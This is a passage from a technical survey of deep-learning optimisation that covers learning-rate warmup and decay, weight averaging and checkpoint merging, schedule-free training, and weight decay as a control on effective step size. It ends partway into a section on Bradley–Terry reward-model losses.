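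As a check, Naganuma and colleagues also computed the best schedule for a linear regression problem, setting each of its 1,000 step sizes separately. This schedule had no warmup, stayed nearly flat for most of the run and then fell sharply. Linear regression has a convex loss, so even for convex losses, the schedule with the best worst-case guarantee need not be the best one for a particular problem. Both networks did best with a warmup over 10% to 30% of the run and a gentler decay. They conclude that applying principles from convex optimisation to deep learning calls for "extreme caution", especially for the early and middle parts of training.

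The conflict with Bu and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Bu and colleagues' 1/√T law held only for runs longer than about 2,500 steps, and all of Naganuma and colleagues' network runs were shorter. The search also found no clear trend in the best peak step size as the WikiText-103 runs got longer, but it could easily have missed the change the law predicts. Doubling the run length changes the peak by a factor of only 1.4, while neighbouring step sizes on the search grid differed by a factor of about 1.6.

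The effect of weight decay is harder to reconcile with the convex bound, which has no term for it. Stronger weight decay favoured schedules that kept the step size high for longer. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay of 0.01, training error was 40.6% with the schedule chosen for that setting and 53.2% with the schedule chosen without weight decay. With no weight decay, the same two schedules gave errors of 10.1% and 7.1% respectively.

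One possible remedy is to analyse how far each update rotates the weights, which depends on their norm as well as on the step size. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) proves a last-iterate bound for weights that move on a sphere, under a version of convexity for curved surfaces. In language-model training, the theory correctly predicts a reversal in the ranking of WSD and cosine that Schaipp and colleagues' method misses. The best rotation schedule approaches linear decay in long runs, the same shape that convex theory gives for the step size.

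### Where warmup comes from

Warmup did not help in linear regression, where the curvature is the same everywhere. Most explanations of warmup in networks therefore start from the fall in curvature early in training, which makes larger steps stable.

Gilmer and colleagues, and later Kalra and Barkeshli, observed that warmup reduces the sharpness, or curvature, of the loss. Self-stabilisation is a plausible mechanism, and a gradual warmup would let it act in small stages.

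Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?*, instead link the curvature to the excess loss Δ. They study optimisers such as Muon and Lion, whose updates have a fixed length, so that the step size is the distance moved. They assume that the loss is *star-convex*, meaning convex along every line to one particular minimiser, and that the parameters stay within a distance D of it. The gradient norm is then at least Δ/D. If K(Δ) bounds the curvature, a step of length η lowers the loss by at least

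ηΔ/D − K(Δ)η²/2,

which is largest at η = Δ/(D·K(Δ)).

This gives a warmup only if the curvature K grows fast enough with the excess loss Δ. If K is constant or linear in Δ, the best step size only falls as training proceeds. Alimisis and colleagues used the linear form to justify warmup for SGD, but Riabinin and colleagues found that curvature grew roughly as the square of the excess loss over whole training runs of language models. With K(Δ) = 1 + Δ² and D = 1, the best step size is about 0.1 at Δ = 10, rises to 0.5 at Δ = 1, and falls back to about 0.1 at Δ = 0.1. The same formula therefore gives both warmup and decay, even without gradient noise.

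They turned this formula into a rule that sets the warmup length automatically. In pretraining runs of Llama-type models, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned warmup in every setting they tried. The rule requires an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, though it still worked when the estimate was moderately wrong. Its derivation depends more heavily on star-convexity, which did not hold for GPT-2 relative to the reference point that Tran and colleagues used.

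## Can averaging weights replace step-size decay in deep networks?

Weight averaging can sometimes replace step-size decay. Averaging the weights from a single training run has matched or beaten decay in several language-model experiments, mostly with small models or short averaging windows, but it did worse than decay on almost every task in a broader benchmark. Its main advantage is that training can continue at a constant step size without a horizon chosen in advance, and a usable model is available at any time.

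### Why the average is usually a good model

Without convexity, averaging weights can produce a point with high loss, as it does for the two minima of the double well. The late iterates of a single run are usually safe to average because they lie in one basin, where the loss stays low on the straight lines between them.

Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that if two networks share the early part of their training and then separate, the loss can stay low along the whole line between them. Checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from one run share even more of their history. The benefit of averaging also depends on the noise level. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. Averaging typically raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points at a step size of 0.2 but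 by only 0.2 points at 0.01, although the single networks were about equally accurate at both step sizes. With too much noise, the gain disappeared. These networks were the end points of different runs, so the result applies only indirectly to checkpoints from one run.

Within a basin, averaging weights cancels oscillation in steep directions. On a quadratic with exact gradients, if each step multiplies the displacement in such a direction by −0.9, four successive displacements are 1, −0.9, 0.81 and −0.73, and their average is 0.05. In a flat direction where the factor is 0.99, the average of four successive displacements is 0.985, slightly worse than the latest value, 0.970.

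A longer averaging window therefore removes more noise but lags further behind in flat directions. In the straight river-valley example, after 10,000 steps of size 0.1, averaging the last 300 iterates lowers the expected loss from −0.074 to −0.097, close to the −0.100 it would be without any bouncing. Averaging the last 5,000 gives only −0.075, because many of those iterates are far upstream. If the valley bends, the average of distant iterates may also lie on one of its walls.

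### Moving averages

Izmailov and colleagues revived the classical Polyak–Ruppert idea for deep learning in 2018 with stochastic weight averaging (SWA). One first trains a network, then continues at a constant or cyclical step size and saves checkpoints. If w̄ is the average of n checkpoints, the next one, w, changes it to

w̄ ← (n w̄ + w)/(n + 1).

An exponential moving average (EMA) gradually forgets old weights instead:

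w̄ ← τ w̄ + (1 − τ) w.

With τ = 0.999, the influence of an iterate halves every 693 steps. A third method, latest weight averaging (LAWA), takes the plain mean of the most recent checkpoints. In all three methods, training continues from w and does not use the average.

In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) added the averaging methods LAWA and EMA to well-tuned runs with cosine decay. They used seven tasks from AlgoPerf, an optimiser benchmark that includes translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. With averaging, runs reached the target score in a mean of 78% of the steps that the baseline needed. An averaging window of about 1% of the run worked well across tasks. The final scores improved only slightly, probably because decay had already removed most of the noise that averaging would cancel.

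### From checkpoint weights to a decay schedule

Take four successive checkpoints θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ from a run with a constant step size, and let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the changes between them. Their mean is

(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4 = θ₀ + ¾d₀ + ½d₁ + ¼d₂.

The multipliers ¾, ½ and ¼ follow linear decay, as in the earlier formula for the average of all iterates. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, give the general rule that the multiplier on each change is the sum of the weights on all later checkpoints. For any decreasing schedule, subtracting each multiplier from the one before it therefore gives the matching weights.

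| Merge | Weights, oldest to newest | Multipliers on d₀, d₁, d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Matching 1 − √s decay | 0.50, 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.13 |
| EMA with τ = ½ | 0.125, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 |

Here s is the fraction of the cooldown completed. An EMA corresponds to a schedule that stays high and falls mostly at the end.

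Tian and colleagues tested merging on a language model with 16.3 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active for each token. After 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant step size, they trained two continuations of 400 billion tokens, one with decay and one without. The best plain mean of checkpoints from the constant run averaged 63.95 on their benchmarks, compared with 63.01 for EMA weights and 62.67 for the best decayed checkpoint. However, the merged model had a higher language-modelling loss, 0.697 against 0.675. Tian and colleagues read this as a sign of better generalisation, but merging still minimised the loss less well than decay did.

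The match is again only approximate, because real decay would change the later gradients. Suppose that each full update multiplies the displacement on a quadratic by r. The plain mean multiplies the initial displacement by (1 + r + r² + r³)/4, whereas real decay multiplies it by

(¼ + ¾r)(½ + ½r)(¾ + ¼r).

At r = 0, where one full update reaches the minimum, these are 0.25 and 0.09. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, expand the product and use its coefficients as checkpoint weights, here 3/32, 13/32, 13/32 and 3/32. This reproduces the end point of decayed gradient descent exactly on every quadratic. They prove that no rule can do so for all smooth, strongly convex losses, because two losses can produce identical checkpoints at a constant step size but different end points under decay.

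The correction matters most over long windows. On public checkpoints from models with 3 billion and 9 billion parameters, the two weighting rules performed about equally over short windows. Over the longest windows, about 1.4 and 1.6 trillion tokens, the corrected weights scored 9 to 11 points higher on mathematics for the smaller model and 33 to 36 points higher for the larger one. The larger model's gap is so wide partly because text generation broke down when its checkpoints were merged by the older rule.

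### Schedule-free training

Schedule-free training, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the average during training as well as at the end. It keeps a fast sequence z and its running average x, and computes each gradient at a point y between them:

y(t) = (1 − β) z(t) + β x(t),

z(t+1) = z(t) − γ g(y(t)),

x(t+1) = (1 − c) x(t) + c z(t+1), with c = 1/(t+1).

The method returns the average, x. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary SGD with averaging, while the usual value, 0.9, keeps y close to x. A new gradient then moves z by a full step but y by only about a tenth of a step, and the rest of its effect on y arrives gradually as z is averaged into x. The AdamW version replaces g with AdamW's update direction. Both versions still need a warmup.

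For convex losses, x has the same kind of guarantee as the average in the basic inequality. Kornowski and Shamir's limit on anytime last-iterate rates does not apply to it, because x is an average. In the worst case, the best constant γ still depends on the length of the run.

In Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, the method is adapted to larger language models. Independent evaluations by Zhang and colleagues in 2024 and Morwani and colleagues in 2025 had found that the original version beat cosine and WSD at medium batch sizes but fell behind at large ones. Defazio made four main changes:

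- *Momentum.* The original AdamW version had dropped Adam's own momentum to save memory. Restoring it made training with large batches stable.
- *Step size.* The size of each step is now roughly the current loss divided by the gradient norm, a variant of a rule due to Polyak, so there is no peak step size to tune. Dividing by the gradient norm also corrects a side effect of averaging. Weight decay tends to hold the weights near a sphere, and an average of points on a sphere lies inside it. Smaller weights have larger gradients in networks with normalisation layers, which would otherwise make the effective step size grow.
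- *Start of averaging.* Averaging begins only after an initial period, so early weights do not slow progress.
- *Long runs.* Later iterates get more weight in the average, and β rises from 0.8 to 0.965. The rise in β depends on the planned length of the run, so this version is not strictly anytime.

Defazio compared ScheduleFree+ with linear decay from a tuned peak step size. With 1,000 training tokens per parameter, ScheduleFree+ reached a lower loss at all four model sizes, from 120 million to 1 billion parameters. For the smallest model, linear decay needed a 45% longer run to reach the same loss. With 100 tokens per parameter, ScheduleFree+ beat linear decay at every size except the largest, 2 billion parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, it did slightly worse than linear decay for the larger models but still beat WSD.

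These are Defazio's own runs, and they don't isolate the effect of replacing step-size decay with averaging, because ScheduleFree+ also uses a modified form of weight decay that Defazio had previously found helpful in long AdamW runs. The weight-decay setting also differed between model sizes, so the method still needs some tuning.

### Predicting long runs

Defazio also reports that the loss of ScheduleFree+ closely follows

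a/√(t + b) + c,

the convex rate with an offset b for the start of training. For a model with 500 million parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, the formula was fitted to the losses between 5% and 15% of the run and predicted nearly all of the remaining curve. The fitted values were a = 20.3, b = 377 and c = 2.07.

This is useful for planning but is weak evidence that the exponent is ½. The fitted formula predicts that the loss falls by only about 0.09 after the fitting window. A power law with exponent 0.37 that matches the formula at both ends of that window would predict a final loss only 0.014 lower. It would put c, the predicted loss of an unlimited run, at 2.01 instead of 2.07, so c is much less certain than the loss at the end of this run.

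### A guarantee without convexity

Ahn and Cutkosky (2024), in *Adam with model exponential moving average is effective for nonconvex optimization*, prove a guarantee for averaging with a version of Adam that limits the size of each update. The guarantee covers non-convex Lipschitz losses, including those with kinks. In the proof, the average arises from treating each step as a decision by an online learner, an algorithm that must choose before it sees the next gradient.

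The method multiplies each update by a random number drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. This makes the expected change in loss equal to the expected inner product of the update and the next gradient. The proof compares Adam's updates with steps of fixed length D in the opposite direction to a weighted average of recent gradients. In this average, a gradient from k steps ago has weight proportional to β^k. Such a step would lower the loss by about D times the norm of the average. Adam does nearly as well, and the total decrease in loss is limited, so the average gradient must be small for most of the run.

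That gradient is a weighted average of the gradients at recent iterates, and the EMA is the average of those iterates with the same weights. The limit on update size keeps the iterates close together, so if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the EMA is close to the average gradient and is also small.

For smooth losses, the EMA at a randomly chosen step has an expected gradient norm of order ε after about 1/ε⁴ steps, which is the best possible rate. SGD without averaging has the same rate, so the theorem does not show that averaging beats decay, and the EMA may still be near a saddle. The theorem also requires settings far from those used in practice. For ε = 0.01, with bounds on the gradient and noise that add up to 1, β is 1 − 10⁻⁶, so both the momentum and the EMA average over about a million steps, compared with about ten for Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9.

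### Comparisons with decay

Ajroldi and colleagues also tried replacing decay entirely with averaging at a constant step size. This gave worse final scores than decay on every task except medical image reconstruction, where results varied widely between runs. They tuned the averaging thoroughly but took most other settings from the baseline, so part of the gap may come from using a peak step size chosen for a run with decay.

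Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) got much closer results in *Anytime Pretraining* when they tuned the constant step size itself. They compared a single constant-step run with cosine runs tuned separately for each horizon, the longest being 32 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The half-life of their EMA was always 4% of the steps so far. They chose the settings at four times the usual budget and kept them from then on. For a model with 150 million parameters, the averaged weights had a validation loss at most 0.0051 higher than cosine at later horizons. At 300 million parameters, their loss was lower than cosine's at every horizon tested from that point on. None of these runs used weight decay.

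Meterez and colleagues also use a linear regression model to explain why averaging can remove the need to know the horizon in advance. By their theorem, in the functional-scaling-law example with p = 1 and q = 2, a step size proportional to t^(−1/3), combined with averaging over the later part of the run, achieves a rate of T^(−2/3) up to logarithms. This matches the rate of the best schedule for a known horizon, whereas the last iterate of a fixed, non-increasing schedule can do no better than T^(−1/2).

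Merging also worked well in continued training on long documents. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained a 513-million-parameter model with 25 combinations of short- and long-document budgets. The average of the last four checkpoints from training at a constant step size closely matched linear decay throughout, while single checkpoints were clearly worse.

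Merging loses its advantage when the decay is long. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that, on a 30-billion-parameter model, merging beat a decay of about 500 billion tokens but gave no improvement over decays of 1 or 1.5 trillion. This fits the growing error that Wang and colleagues found in long merges, although the tests used only one weighting rule. For the main 120-billion-parameter model, merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than single ones while the step size was constant, but the gap nearly closed during the final decay over 5 trillion tokens.

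Developers sometimes use both weight averaging and step-size decay. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports decaying the step size over the last 5 trillion tokens, then choosing a merge of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens for the next stage of training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports no clear gain from merging after decay. The best plain mean scored 0.4396 bits per byte on English text, slightly worse than the 0.4390 of the unmerged checkpoint that the developers kept.

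## Does weight decay still act as a regulariser in deep networks?

Weight decay still reduces overfitting when a network trains for many epochs on little data, but in most modern networks its main effect is to change how far each step rotates the weight vectors. Normalisation layers make the network's function independent of the length of many of these vectors, so penalising their length cannot favour simpler functions. In single-pass training, weight decay therefore works mostly as a second step-size setting.

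### Why the penalty loses its meaning

A normalisation layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the weights w that feed into the layer doubles its inputs too, and the division cancels the change. The loss is then *scale-invariant* in w, meaning that F(αw) = F(w) for every α > 0.

Van Laarhoven's *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) shows that a squared-norm penalty on such weights has no influence on which function fits best. Halving w leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts (λ/2)‖w‖² to a quarter. Shrinking w therefore always lowers the penalised loss, which has no minimiser. For a convex loss, by contrast, the penalty creates a unique minimiser whose location depends partly on λ.

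### The effective step size

The length of w still matters for training. Write w = ru, where r is the length and u the direction. Because the loss depends only on u, the gradient at w is G/r, where G is the gradient at u. An SGD step gives

w − ηG/r = r(u − (η/r²)G).

The direction u has taken a step of size η/r², so η/‖w‖² is the *effective step size*. Halving the weights quadruples it.

The loss does not change along the line through the origin and w, so the gradient is at right angles to w. By Pythagoras, every gradient step lengthens the weights, while decay shortens them:

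‖w(t+1)‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w(t)‖² + η²‖g(t)‖².

Let c be the length of G. For small ηλ, decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step and the gradient adds η²c²/‖w‖². The two balance at the *equilibrium norm*,

‖w‖ = (ηc²/(2λ))^(1/4),

where the effective step size is √(2ηλ)/c and each step turns the weights by √(2ηλ) radians. (Van Laarhoven's paper gives √(η/λ) for the effective step size, but its own formulas lead to √(ηλ).)

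The first row of the table uses the settings of a ResNet-50 run by Defazio, with c set to 1.

| η | λ | Equilibrium norm | Effective step size | Turn per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 4.7 | 0.0045 | 0.26° |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 3.3 | 0.0089 | 0.51° |
| 0.4 | 0.0001 | 6.7 | 0.0089 | 0.51° |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2.7 | 0.0014 | 0.08° |

Quadrupling λ has the same effect on the turn per step as quadrupling η. In Defazio's ImageNet run with a constant step size, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm started at a different value in each normalised layer, but all the ratios soon approached the predicted √(2λ/η), about 0.045. Weight decay thus makes these layers turn at the same rate, which helps explain why one step size can work for all of them.

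Near equilibrium, a deviation in ‖w‖² shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(4ηλ) steps. For the first row that is 25,000 steps, or five epochs of ImageNet at a batch size of 256. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, call ηλ the "intrinsic learning rate". Their experiments suggest that the function the network computes also settles in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ).

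Without decay, the weights only grow. If c stays constant, ‖w‖² approaches ηc√(2t), so the effective step size approaches 1/(c√(2t)) regardless of η. A constant step size without decay therefore behaves like the 1/√t schedule of convex theory. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that the effective step size fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs without decay, but stayed roughly constant within each stage of the schedule when decay was used. In networks with batch normalisation, this difference accounted for nearly all of decay's benefit on new examples.

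*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes a result by Li and Arora that an increasing step size can replace weight decay completely. For plain SGD, the step size must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ)² per step, where η is the original step size. With ηλ = 0.00001, the step size grows by a factor of about 22,000 over 500,000 steps.

### The decoupled decay of AdamW

For plain SGD, a squared-norm penalty and weight decay are equivalent. The penalty's gradient is λw, so a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that this equivalence fails for Adam, which divides the whole gradient, including the penalty's part, by its typical size.

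When an L2 penalty is added to the loss, Adam regularises parameters with large gradients much less than those with small ones, because it divides the penalty's gradient by each parameter's typical gradient size. For example, if two parameters both equal 1 and have typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, a penalty with λ = 0.001 pulls the first towards zero by about 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η. AdamW *decouples* the decay by applying it outside the division, so both parameters shrink by the same fraction. If Adam's divisors were constant, this would equal a penalty weighted by those divisors, but they change at every step, so AdamW has no fixed penalised objective.

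Loshchilov and Hutter found that decoupling lowered the test error on image-recognition datasets by about 15% in relative terms and made the best decay depend much less on the step size. Their version multiplies the decay by the schedule's shape but not by its peak. PyTorch's default multiplies the decay λ by the whole step size η(t), so changing the peak step size also changes the decay.

The weight norm also has an equilibrium under AdamW. Each of the d weights in a layer moves by roughly η per step, regardless of the gradient's scale, so the effective step size is η/‖w‖ instead of η/‖w‖². Ignoring momentum, each step adds about η²d to ‖w‖² and weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². These balance when a typical weight has size √(η/(2λ)). At η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this size is about 0.07, and each step changes the weight vector by √(2ηλ), or about 1.4%, of its norm.

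### How the schedule changes the decay

When weight decay is multiplied by the step size η, it weakens as η falls. Suppose that ηλ starts at 0.0001, where λ is the decay coefficient, and that η falls linearly to zero over 100,000 steps. Decay alone would shrink the weights by 61% in the first tenth of the run but by only 5% in the last tenth, so their norm late in training depends mostly on earlier steps.

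The schedule also changes the equilibrium. In the ResNet example, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 at first reduces the effective step size tenfold, from 0.0045 to 0.00045. The weight norm then shrinks slowly from 4.7 towards 2.7, which raises the effective step size to 0.0014, about a third of its original value. This adjustment has a time constant of 250,000 steps, so the net reduction depends on λ and on how long training continues. Because of this interaction, tuning the schedule first and the decay afterwards is a mistake. The interaction may also explain why Naganuma and colleagues found different best schedules with and without decay.

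The same mechanism explains the late rise in gradient norms that Defazio observed in a language model. Under a falling schedule, the equilibrium ratio √(2λ/η(t)) grows without limit. The actual ratio rises with it until the steps become too small for the weights to adjust in time. Defazio replaces λ with λη(t)/η_max, where η_max is the peak step size, so that the shrinkage is proportional to η(t)². The equilibrium norm then stays constant and the effective step size falls in proportion to η(t), as intended. In that model, trained on 200 billion tokens, this removed most of the rise and lowered the loss. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports similarly stable norms, and better performance, with another optimiser, Scion.

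*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) derives the same rule from the Robbins–Monro conditions. With ordinary decay at λ = 0.1, gradient descent on ½(w − 1)² converges to 0.91 instead of 1, just as it would with a penalty. If the decay is proportional to η(t)² and the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the total pull towards zero is finite, and SGD on a strongly convex loss still converges to the minimiser of the original loss.

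Apte tested the rule with Muon on four mixture-of-experts language models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The models had 73 to 932 million parameters and were trained with a cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of its peak. With rescaled decay, they needed 22% to 29% fewer steps to match the final loss they reached with ordinary decay. In the largest model, rescaled decay lowered the final loss from 2.675 to 2.630.

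The effective step size offers a simpler explanation than the asymptotic theorem. In the largest model, ordinary decay shrank the weights by about 60% from their peak, so the steps relative to the weights fell only about fourfold while the nominal step size fell tenfold. With rescaled decay, the weights kept their length and the relative steps fell nearly tenfold. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because both runs used λ = 0.1, and with the same λ the rescaled rule applies about 27% less total decay on that schedule. Tuning λ separately for each rule might have narrowed the gap.

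### Matching effective step sizes in language models

Transformers are only partly scale-invariant, so the theory above may not apply to them. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. In nearly single-pass training, the gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without decay, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final *training* loss. They reproduced the whole loss curve without decay by changing the schedule to match the η/‖w‖ of the runs with decay.

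Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, made this test much more precise. They gave four runs very different step-size schedules (WSD, rising, falling and oscillating) and rescaled the weights at every step so that η/‖w‖ was the same in all four. In 26 such comparisons, across several architectures, datasets and optimisers, the median difference in loss was 0.0025 and none exceeded 0.005. For comparison, changing only the random initialisation of one model shifted its loss by an average of 0.011.

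Adjusting only the step size of a run without decay brought its loss to within 0.0048, on average, of a run with a decay of 0.1. In another run, the weights were allowed to grow faster late in training, which reduced the effective step size. That run ended with a lower loss than ordinary decay of 0.3, which shows that the benefit does not come from small weights.

This also explains why runs with weight decay often look worse at first and better at the end. Decay keeps the effective step size high and, as with a WSD schedule, noise hides the extra progress until the steps become small. Liu and colleagues fitted a functional scaling law using η/‖w‖ instead of η, and it also predicted runs with a method that fixes the length of the weights. Its error on those runs was 0.021, compared with 0.251 for the version based on η.

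Exact scale invariance cannot be the whole reason for the match. Fixing the learnable gains of the normalisation layers makes a model more scale-invariant, yet it raised the mismatch from 0.005 to 0.018. Liu and colleagues do not identify the cause. They also limit their claim to the loss, since two models with the same loss may differ in what they have learned.

### Transferring step sizes between widths

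Developers often tune the step size η on a narrow network and then adapt it for a wide one. Under the maximal-update parameterisation (µP) with Adam, they divide η by m when the width grows by a factor of m. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* that this works well in long runs only if developers also multiply the weight decay coefficient λ by m, which keeps ηλ constant.

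That seems to contradict µP. At equilibrium, the relative change in the weights per step is proportional to √(ηλ). For a network 16 times as wide, ordinary decay makes this change four times smaller, as µP requires, while the adjusted decay leaves it the same.

Kosson and colleagues trained Llama-type networks with AdamW and measured how much a given relative change in a layer's weights altered its outputs. µP assumes that this sensitivity grows as the square root of the width. The sensitivity followed this pattern only briefly at the start of training, then fell to about 1 at every width. After that, networks of different widths need the same relative weight changes, which a constant ηλ provides. In their view, µP mainly acts as an extra warmup for wide networks, and longer explicit warmups can largely replace it.

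### When decay makes training unstable

Shrinking scale-invariant weights also sharpens the loss. Halving them doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. *Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) uses the usual stability limit on curvature, 2/η, to derive a minimum weight norm of √(ηρ/2), where ρ is the largest curvature at unit norm. At η = 0.1 and ρ = 20, this minimum is 1. With c = 1, the equilibrium norm falls that low only when λ reaches 0.05, but if the gradients become ten times smaller, λ = 0.0005 is enough. Strong decay is therefore most dangerous when the gradients are small, because they then do little to increase the norm.

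Li and colleagues trained a 187-million-parameter Transformer with weight decay of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with a range of decay values. In both, stronger decay made the loss spike more often. In small networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, the spikes appeared only with batch or layer normalisation. They coincided with periods when a layer's weights stayed below a similar limit, calculated from the curvature along the gradient.

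Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, give an exact rule for how the effective step size changes. Let Φ(t) = η(t)/((1 − η(t)λ)‖w(t)‖²), which is the earlier definition with a small correction for decay. For SGD,

Φ(t+1) = BΦ(t) / (1 + Φ(t)²c²),

B = (η(t+1)/η(t)) / ((1 − η(t)λ)(1 − η(t+1)λ)).

The denominator of the first formula comes from the growth of the weights, while B combines the schedule and the decay. If B is at most 1, the effective step size cannot rise. With weight decay and a constant step size, B is slightly above 1, for example 1.00002 in the ResNet case. The nominal step size must fall by a fraction of about 2ηλ at every step to bring B down to 1.

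To test whether B matters, Amin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with step sizes that held B constant. Accuracy peaked at B = 1 and fell by more than 20 percentage points when B was 2% higher or lower. B compounds at every step, which helps explain the sharp peak. Over 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.98 per step reduces the effective step size to less than a hundred-millionth of its initial value. A constant step size without decay also gives B = 1, so the experiment does not show that normalised layers need decay.

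They also solved a noiseless regression problem with normalised weights, in which a constant step size and constant decay have a single, unstable balance point, so the parameters spiral away from it. At their experimental setting of ηλ = 0.025, a small deviation grows by a factor of e in about 80 steps, but at the ResNet value of 0.00001 this takes about 200,000 steps. The steady ratios in Defazio's ResNet do not contradict this result, because minibatch noise there offsets the decay at a much smaller effective step size, while in the noiseless model only very large steps that overshoot can offset it.

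### Many epochs on little data

The case for weight decay as a regulariser is strongest when data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. At the usual decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on new text than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each. When they tuned decay, step size and epochs together, larger models did consistently better. The best decay was 0.8 for the smallest model (150 million parameters) and 3.2 for the two largest.

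Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the effect across hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and 16 epochs. In the simplest version of their law, repetition adds

P · R · N/U

to the loss, where R is the number of extra epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the coefficient P by about 70%, which allows roughly three times as many extra epochs for the same penalty. The stronger setting overtakes the standard one only beyond a certain compute budget.

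Too little weight decay can also distort comparisons between methods. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) first reproduced a reported advantage over ordinary language models for diffusion language models, which learn to restore masked text. With 100 million distinct tokens and a decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model had a loss of 3.88. When both used strong, tuned decay, their losses were about equal.

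*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no benefit from weight decay in 1-billion-parameter models trained for a single pass over 96 billion tokens, and both kinds of model converged faster without it. This differs from D'Angelo and colleagues' GPT-2 result, but if decay acts through the effective step size, its benefit should depend on the step-size schedule.

None of this means that weight decay limits overfitting by favouring small weights. Across Kim and colleagues' best settings, ηλ ranged from 0.0024 to 0.0048 and varied less than λ, as one would expect if the product mattered most. Four models are too few to establish this, and Lovelace and colleagues kept the step size fixed, so neither study separates the two mechanisms.

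Image classifiers provide more direct evidence. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks that ended with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors, so the norm cannot explain the difference. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, test error depended mainly on the product ηλ and was lowest near 0.005. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that decay keeps the training loss, and with it the gradient noise, from vanishing, and that this noise steers training towards functions that are less sensitive to changes in the parameters.

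### Weights whose scale still matters

Weight decay still acts as an ordinary penalty on parameters that are not scale-invariant. The clearest example is a classifier's output layer, where decay stops the unlimited growth that the cross-entropy loss can otherwise cause, just as a penalty gives the logistic loss a minimiser. Attention matrices are another example unless the model normalises its queries and keys, because larger weights make attention more concentrated. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that decay regularises these matrices and that the gap between training and validation loss narrows steadily as decay increases.

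The size of the weights also matters for numerical precision. Language models often train in bfloat16, which stores only 7 bits of each number's fraction, so a small update to a large weight can be lost to rounding. In D'Angelo and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments with longer texts and a step size of 0.001, every bfloat16 run without decay diverged late in training. Runs with decay remained stable, as did runs without decay in the more precise float32 format.

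## What does the theory say about training a reward model?

If the features are fixed and only a linear output layer is trained, fitting a reward model is logistic regression, and the convex guarantees apply. Even then, the comparisons may not determine how large the rewards should be, and the error is small only for the kinds of difference that appear in the comparisons. Fine-tuning the whole network makes the problem non-convex. In one study, fine-tuned reward models did best on new comparisons after a single pass through the data.

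### From comparisons to a loss

Bradley and Terry's 1952 model gives each response a score r and a strength e^r. It assumes that a response wins a comparison with probability equal to its share of the total strength. Response A therefore beats response B with probability

e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For independent comparisons, the probability of all the choices is a product, so minus its logarithm is a sum with one term per comparison:

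−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss. It equals log(1 + e^(−m)), the logistic loss, where m is the margin r(preferred) − r(rejected). A model that scores the preferred response at 2 and the rejected one at 1 assigns a probability of 73% to the observed choice and has a loss of 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31.

### Where the loss is convex

The second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is σ(m)σ(−m), which is always positive.

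| Margin | Predicted probability | Loss | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
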